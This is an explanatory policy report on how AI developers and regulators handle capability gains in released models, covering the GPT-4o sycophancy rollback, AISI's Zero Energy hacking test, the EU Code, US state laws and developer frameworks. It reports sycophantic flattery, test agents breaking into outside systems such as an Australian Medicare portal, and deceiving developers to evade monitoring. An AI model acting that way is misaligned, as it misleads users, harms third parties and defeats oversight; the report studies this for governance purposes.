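The full set of checks probably wouldn't have caught the problem, although red-teamers might have noticed it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its launch tests for any model measured it. The lighter treatment of updates matters more for dangerous abilities, because updates could skip the tests that would detect a gain in hacking or biology skills. OpenAI's 2023 framework had called for new tests after any non-trivial change, but someone has to judge which changes are trivial, and OpenAI's expectations for this update were badly wrong.

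### Four days to reverse an update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, its staff watched early usage and internal signals, including feedback from users, many of whom complained. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as they intended.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The change required no retraining and was meant to reduce most of the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The rollback was complete about four days after the update had reached everyone.

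This is close to what O'Brien and colleagues had recommended in 2023: contain the damage first, then fix the cause. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because OpenAI controlled the model, the earlier version was ready to use, and customers had had only a few days to get used to the new one. A rollback would be less effective for the developer of Larch. Restoring the January weights would undo the April update, but the June scaffold would still be available, and with it those weights solve 52 exercises, well above the 30 that the developer's testers originally measured.

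In its longer account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

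These changes should make a similar failure less likely, but the fault was in the model's behaviour, and nobody suggested that the update had given GPT-4o a dangerous ability. Millions of people could see the flattery in ordinary conversation, and many complained. Most of them would not notice an improvement in the model's hacking ability, and the few who did might welcome it rather than complain.

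### AISI's test of the Astra models

Outside institutes can test models directly for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder network called Zero Energy. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

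Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but it left none in this one. It gave the models the goal of controlling the company's research systems, but no login details or advice on how to proceed. It also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

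| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

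The test also depended on a large token budget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. AISI had used budgets of up to 50 million in its earlier research on hacking tasks. With that limit, at least half of these runs would have stopped before they succeeded, unless the model had found a shorter way, and testers might have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was unreliable.

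AISI listed several reasons not to apply the result directly to real companies. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. It still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

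Other limits make the result an underestimate. AISI called it "a floor, not a ceiling", and noted that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve the models' performance. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. Giving them open access would have carried risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

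### What was known at release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's report. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the card rated the model Critical for hacking, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

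AISI's test therefore gave independent support for the second way of reaching the Critical level, rather than uncovering a danger that OpenAI had missed. It also added figures for reliability, time and cost, which are useful to defenders because a successful attack that costs $168 is a very different threat from one that costs $100,000.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside assessment from around the model's release, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that it did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. In AISI's test, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and AISI's configuration error made its network easier to attack. But anyone who had read only Irregular's assessment would probably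 have underestimated the model.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The public saw the results after the release, but the test took place before it and so couldn't reveal anything the model gained in use.

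GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of a model tested after release, because it came out in July and AISI can hardly have finished Zero Energy before September. The model failed every attempt, but Thesis9 notes that AISI warned it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI could try again whenever a better scaffold appears. Now that the network exists, a dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to only about $2,000.

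Retesting GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network would reveal much less, because the model already succeeds every time and further gains could show up only as faster or cheaper attacks. AISI plans a new version of the test that starts some runs outside the network and others inside, to measure breaking in separately from moving around afterwards. Defenders may not have long to use the results. The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that such models are four to six months behind the frontier.

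## 2025 to 2027: legal duties to monitor, reassess and report

Until August 2025, a developer that found a new ability in a released model had little to follow except its own framework. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply that month, and California's law on frontier models followed in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ mainly in what creates a duty. A rise in a released model's abilities can be enough in Europe, while duties in the three states mostly arise when the developer releases a modified model or when people are seriously harmed.

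### What binds a developer in Europe

The strictest rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as a risk that is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act currently presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, secure them, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It doesn't specify which tests to run or how often to repeat them.

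*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security and cites the articles of the EU AI Act behind each one. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office, the Commission's body for these models, then focuses on whether they follow it. Developers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show another way that they meet them.

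The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate" and "materially", and it will probably take some contested cases to establish how strictly the Commission reads them.

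### Monitoring and trigger points

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories run quick, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access, in the computation available for each task, or in the model's "affordances", such as the tools it can use. This list is much better than the effective compute and calendar intervals of the first frameworks. A developer that used every trigger on it would have retested the invented model Larch in March, when the developer lifted the usage cap, as well as after the April update. But the list only gives examples, and a signatory could justify a shorter one.

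If the quick tests or other evidence look worrying, signatories deepen their assessment. In a full assessment, they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. They do this before release and again whenever certain changes occur, but needn't repeat any part that is still valid.

Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring from a model's release to its retirement. Signatories must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods for them to consider, including common ones such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logs. Another is to watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for new patterns of use, which is probably how a developer would find something like the free scaffold a stranger published for Larch in June.

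Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Independent access may be the most valuable part of the measure, because outsiders can look for abilities that the developer has no commercial reason to find.

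A signatory can skip this access for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks. This condition is reasonable for a small model resembling an old one, but lightweight benchmarks may hide differences that appear only with more computation. AISI found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, so two models could score the same on a short test but differ widely at 50 million tokens. The exemption doesn't apply if the developer knows of a difference that could materially increase the risk, but the developer might not know that such a difference exists.

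The monitoring period ends when the developer stops offering the model, but people can keep running an open-weight model and building new scaffolds for it long after that.

### When a developer must update its model report

Before release, a signatory writes a model report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the decision that they are acceptable to include a safety margin for later capability gains and weak elicitation. The Code sets no figure comparable to Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, which the AI Office can check later.

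Measure 7.6 is the most important for changes after release. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- The model's abilities have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per task.
- People use the model differently or have built it into different systems.
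- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Testing methods have improved, or other evidence suggests that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

A new scaffold can therefore require an update even if the weights are the same and somebody else wrote the software. A discovery about testing can also require one, such as AISI's finding that tests with ordinary token budgets understate what models can do.

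If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. If something else triggers the update, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the trigger. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest.

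A signatory also has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, the interval Anthropic adopted for its own tests in 2024. It can skip the update if a more capable model will replace this one at the top of its range within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. The last exception is risky because a developer can't know that abilities haven't changed without testing them. Larch's developer could have claimed the exception in good faith if it had looked only at weights and official tools. The Code's quick tests should prevent this, provided the developer has chosen sensible triggers.

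If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The signatory also has to act if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. These options resemble the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the measure lets the developer choose among them and sets no deadline. Read literally, it allows continued use only while the risk is acceptable, which suggests that the developer should suspend a dangerous model during repairs. A developer might argue, however, that it can keep the model available while it strengthens the safeguards.

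### Deadlines for serious incidents

The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported without undue delay. Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this into fixed deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
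| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

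A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, does not require an incident report, but it can be a reason to update the model report. If a serious incident happens later, the developer has to disclose any related pattern of near misses that its monitoring detected.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

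The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If a developer trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then used another 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws would apply. A customer's scaffold doesn't add to the total, even if it greatly improves the model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
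| Modified model | New public report when the developer releases a "substantially modified" version | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
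| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of the laws directly requires a new risk assessment for a modified model. A large developer must publish summaries of the assessments it does under its own framework, so if the framework calls for no new assessment, the developer has little to summarise. The developer also explains in the framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and a developer with the same expectation might conclude that no report was due. The EU Code makes that conclusion harder to justify, because it specifically mentions post-training, tools and computation per task.

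The deadlines for incidents differ more than the definition, which is the same in all three states. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

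A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights and kept them for a year without hurting anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft in any of the three states. The EU Code would give the developer five days to report it.

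This is narrower than the purpose the legislators described. The California Legislature found that prompt reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that could threaten the public, and the New York State Senate gave a similar reason. But if a dangerous ability emerges without causing harm or involving deception, the developer does not have to report it.

New York may be able to close some of this gap. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law. The statute lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for notice when a released model crosses a capability threshold, although the law's examples mostly concern incidents and sharing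 frameworks.

Illinois has the only audit requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit mainly checks compliance, a developer with a weak retesting rule could pass by following that rule.

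The fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue even at the minimum revenue for a large developer. It may matter more that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise to retest released models enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change an inconvenient rule in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

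None of the three laws lets a state order a dangerous model off the market, and the federal order that preceded the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls instead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", which includes released models. The companies also promise an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that any problems are fixed, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

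The Accord doesn't set capability thresholds, say how often to retest a model, or require companies to tell the government what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the same article, Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

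On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The December deadline concerns who does the checking. The January standards and the companies themselves will determine whether anyone has to retest a released model, and how often.

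### A new scaffold under each set of rules

Suppose Larch's developer runs its July test in 2027, when the EU rules, the California and New York laws and parts of the Illinois law are in effect. A customer has built a scaffold that lets Larch solve 66 hacking exercises, above the threshold of 60. The developer searches its logs and finds no sign of an attack. It is a large developer that has signed both the EU Code and the Accord, and it reported the April update properly, so only the scaffold is new.

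In the EU, the test result undermines the developer's claim that Larch is below the threshold. The developer has to do a full assessment and update its model report within a reasonable time. If it approves the update on a Friday, the AI Office must normally receive it by the following Friday. The developer does not have to file an incident report, because no incident has occurred, and it has no general duty to warn other customers. It might have to publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

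The risk from Larch can still be acceptable after the model crosses a threshold if the developer's existing safeguards are strong enough for the higher level. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. If the developer hadn't signed the Code, it would still have to assess and reduce the risk under the AI Act, but the Code's schedule for updating the model report wouldn't apply.

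In California and New York, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone about the result itself, because it hasn't released a modified version and nothing has happened that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. But large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. If the developer's own staff use Larch with similar software, the July result might belong in the next summary.

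The developer may still have to act, because both states require it to follow its framework. If the framework calls for stronger safeguards at 60 exercises, whatever software the testers use, the developer could be fined for ignoring the result. There may be no violation if the framework covers only new models or changes by the developer. If the developer keeps claiming publicly that Larch is below the threshold, it could also be making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which both laws prohibit.

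In Illinois, the duty to follow a published framework doesn't begin until January 2028, so the developer's obligations in July 2027 would be lighter still. A year later, they would be similar to California's, and an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework.

Under the Accord, the developer should detect the problem through its monitoring, its internal team should make sure somebody fixes it, and its board committee should be told. The developer does not have to tell anyone outside the company, except perhaps the auditor.

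If the logs had shown a successful attack using the scaffold, the developer would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU. The states would still require a report only if the attack caused catastrophic harm or fell into another reportable category. If the attack cost a company $200 million and injured nobody, the loss would be well below the $1 billion threshold.

### The Australian breach

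In June 2026, an OpenAI agent still in testing broke into an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models being tested got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments.

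Post-market monitoring rules don't cover a system that isn't yet on the market, but incident rules can. Signatories of the EU Code agree to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development before release. If the Australian breach had counted as a serious incident, OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. A breach with minor effects outside the EU may not count, though, and any report would have gone to the AI Office and perhaps to authorities in EU countries.

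The state laws aren't limited to released models either. California's incident report form, for example, has to include whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. Only SB 53 was in force in June, and it probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't cover the same breach in 2027, for the same reason. SB 53 would have required a report, however, if the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

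Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. California officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

The Accord, signed after the breach, addresses the problem most directly, because the companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But it doesn't commit them to notify a system's owner if one of their models breaks in. The EU Code and the three state laws don't require this either, so OpenAI could have met every deadline in them without telling the Australian government anything.

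## Late 2025: what outside reviews found missing from the frameworks

The American state laws mostly hold a large developer to its own framework, so whether anyone retests a released model can depend on what the company chose to write there. In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. METR and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed many of the same documents and reached somewhat different conclusions.

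### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework could score 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (exemplary). A company scored higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may". One researcher drafted the governance scores and another drafted the rest, then two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores. It considered only the frameworks, because a research paper or a report on one model may describe something the company did once without committing to do it again.

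Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

The scores are low partly because the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%. That seems a fairer target than 100%, because at least one company has already put each of those provisions in writing.

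### Scores on what happens after release

The overall scores are a poor guide to how a company handles change after release, because the five criteria in this table make up only about 5% of the total.

| Company | Schedule for retesting | Accounting for post-training enhancements | Checking that safeguards still work | Looking for new risks after release | Adding new risks to its assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
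| Anthropic | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
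| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Anthropic got full marks for its schedule because version 2.2 of its policy required new tests after fourfold growth or six months. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. Naver scored slightly less, although it planned to test twice as often. These scores illustrate a limit that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored whether a framework contains a process but couldn't judge whether the process works well, so a company can score 100% for an interval that turns out to be too long.

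Some of the zeros are harsh. Amazon got one because its promise to retest released models before major updates came with no fixed interval.

OpenAI's zero is harder to excuse because OpenAI accepts in its framework that scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, and therefore treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. It also promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". OpenAI scored 90% for the thoroughness of its elicitation, the highest mark of the twelve, but it set no date for repeating that work.

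No company scored above 50% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements. To score higher, a company had to describe its method in detail, or state the size of its safety margin and justify it with forecasts. Anthropic scored 50% with a margin that covered only widely accessible techniques and had no figure attached. Microsoft scored 50% for the quick tests it runs every six months. Stelling and colleagues also wanted companies to account for how much more reasoning models benefit from extra computation.

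Few companies tracked changes outside their own models, such as better scaffolds or the falling cost of eliciting an ability. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this measure. The developer of the invented model Larch would have needed such tracking to learn about the free scaffold in June.

The last two columns of the table concern dangers that a framework doesn't yet cover. Meta did best, because it holds workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes, designs tests for any it finds, and allows for "entirely novel risk domains". But it runs such an exercise only if a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which could be rather late. OpenAI scored 10% because it said it may start to track a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm, but didn't describe how an unexpected finding in use would lead to a new threat analysis. Its 2023 framework had a workstream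 dedicated to adding new risk categories.

Better scores in those two columns wouldn't have helped with Larch, because its developer already had a threshold for hacking. For known dangers, when developers retest and how they treat enhancements matter more.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some promises had become weaker. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google said it would update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, by running further attacks on the model and revising its threat models. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google wrote only that it "may" update the safety case if monitoring after release made this necessary. It also removed a list of the evidence that such monitoring should use. Google may have continued to use everything on the list, but outsiders could no longer hold it to that.

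### Where the reviewers disagree

METR credits nine companies with provisions on the timing of tests, but three of them, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for their schedules in the SaferAI study. This is probably because METR counts provisions on when companies test, including before release, as well as how often, while Stelling and colleagues wanted a regular schedule. The stricter reading is more useful for a released model, although it undervalues Amazon's rule about updates. The reviewers agree that Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had no regular testing schedule. They also agree about elicitation, for which the seven companies that METR credits are the only ones that scored above zero.

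The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight companies and found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It describes the other five companies' frameworks without scoring them. Its headings match SaferAI's, so the two reviews aren't fully independent. For OpenAI and Meta, it mentions only tests before release or around the end of training, which supports the zeros SaferAI gave them.

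xAI is a less clear case. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continuously measures its models' safety on public benchmarks and monitors how people use its Grok model on the social network X. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% both for its retesting schedule and for checking its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate. A company can watch public conversations all day and still never run a dangerous-capability test with better tools.

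The reviewers also rank companies differently. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but Google DeepMind ranked ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's broader safety index and in another scorecard, AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their study's focus on written promises, because the other two also credit work such as published safety research.

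### Why leaving this out creates a gap

A low score for retesting matters because of how frameworks operate. The argument has five steps:

1. A developer matches a model's safeguards to its measured ability.
2. The measurement describes one version of the model, tested with the methods that the developer had before release.
3. After release, the model's ability in use can rise, or people can discover that it was higher all along.
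4. The model can then be above the threshold with safeguards meant for a model below it. If nothing obliges the developer to measure again, it may not notice.
5. Noticing achieves little if the developer hasn't prepared a response for a model that customers already use.

If all this is right, a developer can fail to meet its own standard without anyone deciding to ignore it. Larch's developer was in this position until the July test.

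AISI's experiments with larger token budgets are good evidence that a model's ability in use can rise substantially. The argument doesn't establish how often such a rise takes a released model over a threshold. A model that starts far below every threshold may never come close to one. The argument is strongest for models that only just passed their tests, and developers know which models those are.

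Many frameworks may be weakest on incident response. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to launch a model, but only four did for explaining what they would do in an incident. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model at its highest thresholds but, according to Stelling and colleagues, didn't address withdrawing one already in use. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. METR found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but its list of common elements has no separate entry for withdrawing a released model.

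### Inability arguments

One way to defend a release is with an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question. Stelling and colleagues also describe control arguments (that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it) and alignment arguments (that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful).

A gain in ability after release most weakens a safety argument that relies on the model being unable to do harm. Suppose two developers each host a model that can't hack well, and a new scaffold makes both models good at it. One developer had installed a classifier that blocks hacking requests, and had tested it on the assumption that the model might be dangerous. The classifier will probably still block most of those requests. The other developer had relied on the model's inability and installed no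 classifier, so nothing blocks the requests. It may also have kept fewer records and trained fewer people to investigate, since it didn't expect to need them.

The evidence for inability also ages in a way that developers can estimate roughly. Suppose a developer is 95% confident at release that its model is below a threshold, and each month there is a 2% chance that some new method takes it over. After a year without another test, its confidence should be

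0.95 × 0.98^12 ≈ 0.75

If the developer tests again every six months with the latest methods, and each good result restores its confidence to 95%, that confidence never falls below about 84%. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the monthly chance. But a claim that a model can't do something should come with a date and a list of the methods testers tried.

A good starting point is Microsoft's suggestion, in its framework, that a model's documentation could name tasks that the model "robustly fails to complete" and would have to complete to receive a high or critical risk rating. Testers could repeat those tasks whenever a better scaffold appears. If the model fails again, the inability argument still holds for the methods they used. If it completes enough of the tasks, the developer needs a different argument.

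Developers of open-weight models depend on inability arguments more than other developers do, because users can remove almost any safeguard. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was largely an inability argument.

### Replacement and buffers

One objection is that developers replace models within months, so an old test result doesn't stay in use for long. Google relies on a similar argument in its framework. It reassesses new versions of a model that show material gains, but only "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model".

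This makes sense as long as the newer model stays below the threshold, because if it falls short when tested with the latest tools, the older model almost certainly would too. But if the newer model crosses the threshold, it gets stronger safeguards while the older one keeps its original safeguards and its old test result. Someone who wants help with hacking then has a reason to go back to the older model, and a new scaffold might take that model over the threshold as well. Replacement therefore closes the gap only if the developer retires the older model or retests it when its successor crosses a threshold. Retirement can take a while. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI had to roll back its April 2025 update. If a model is open-weight, people can keep running copies of it indefinitely.

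A company might also answer that its capability buffer already covers later gains. Whether it does depends on the time until the next test. If enhancements multiply a model's effective compute by *g* each year, a buffer of size *B* lasts

ln *B* / ln *g* years

A sixfold buffer, the size Anthropic and Google first chose, would last about 20 months if enhancements improved models threefold a year, and about nine months if they improved them tenfold. Both estimates assume the model starts with exactly the planned buffer and the dangerous skill improves as fast as other skills.

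Google's version 3.0 follows this logic without the numbers. It sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model could reach a capability threshold between assessments. But the framework doesn't say how often assessments take place, so outsiders can't work out how large the buffer between the two thresholds needs to be. The Future of Life Institute notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for hacking but not the capability threshold, and that Google responded with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

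Buffers are a good way to handle capability gains after release when a company states their size, measures them in terms of the dangerous skill itself, and schedules the next test before they run out. They are nearly the only option for open-weight models, but those buffers have to last for years, and nobody can forecast enhancements that far ahead with much confidence.

### Stronger safeguards than the tests require

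A developer can also protect a model as though it were already above the threshold, so that the right safeguards are in place if its ability later rises. For a hosted model, this is the most convincing reply to the gap argument because it works even if nobody notices the rise.

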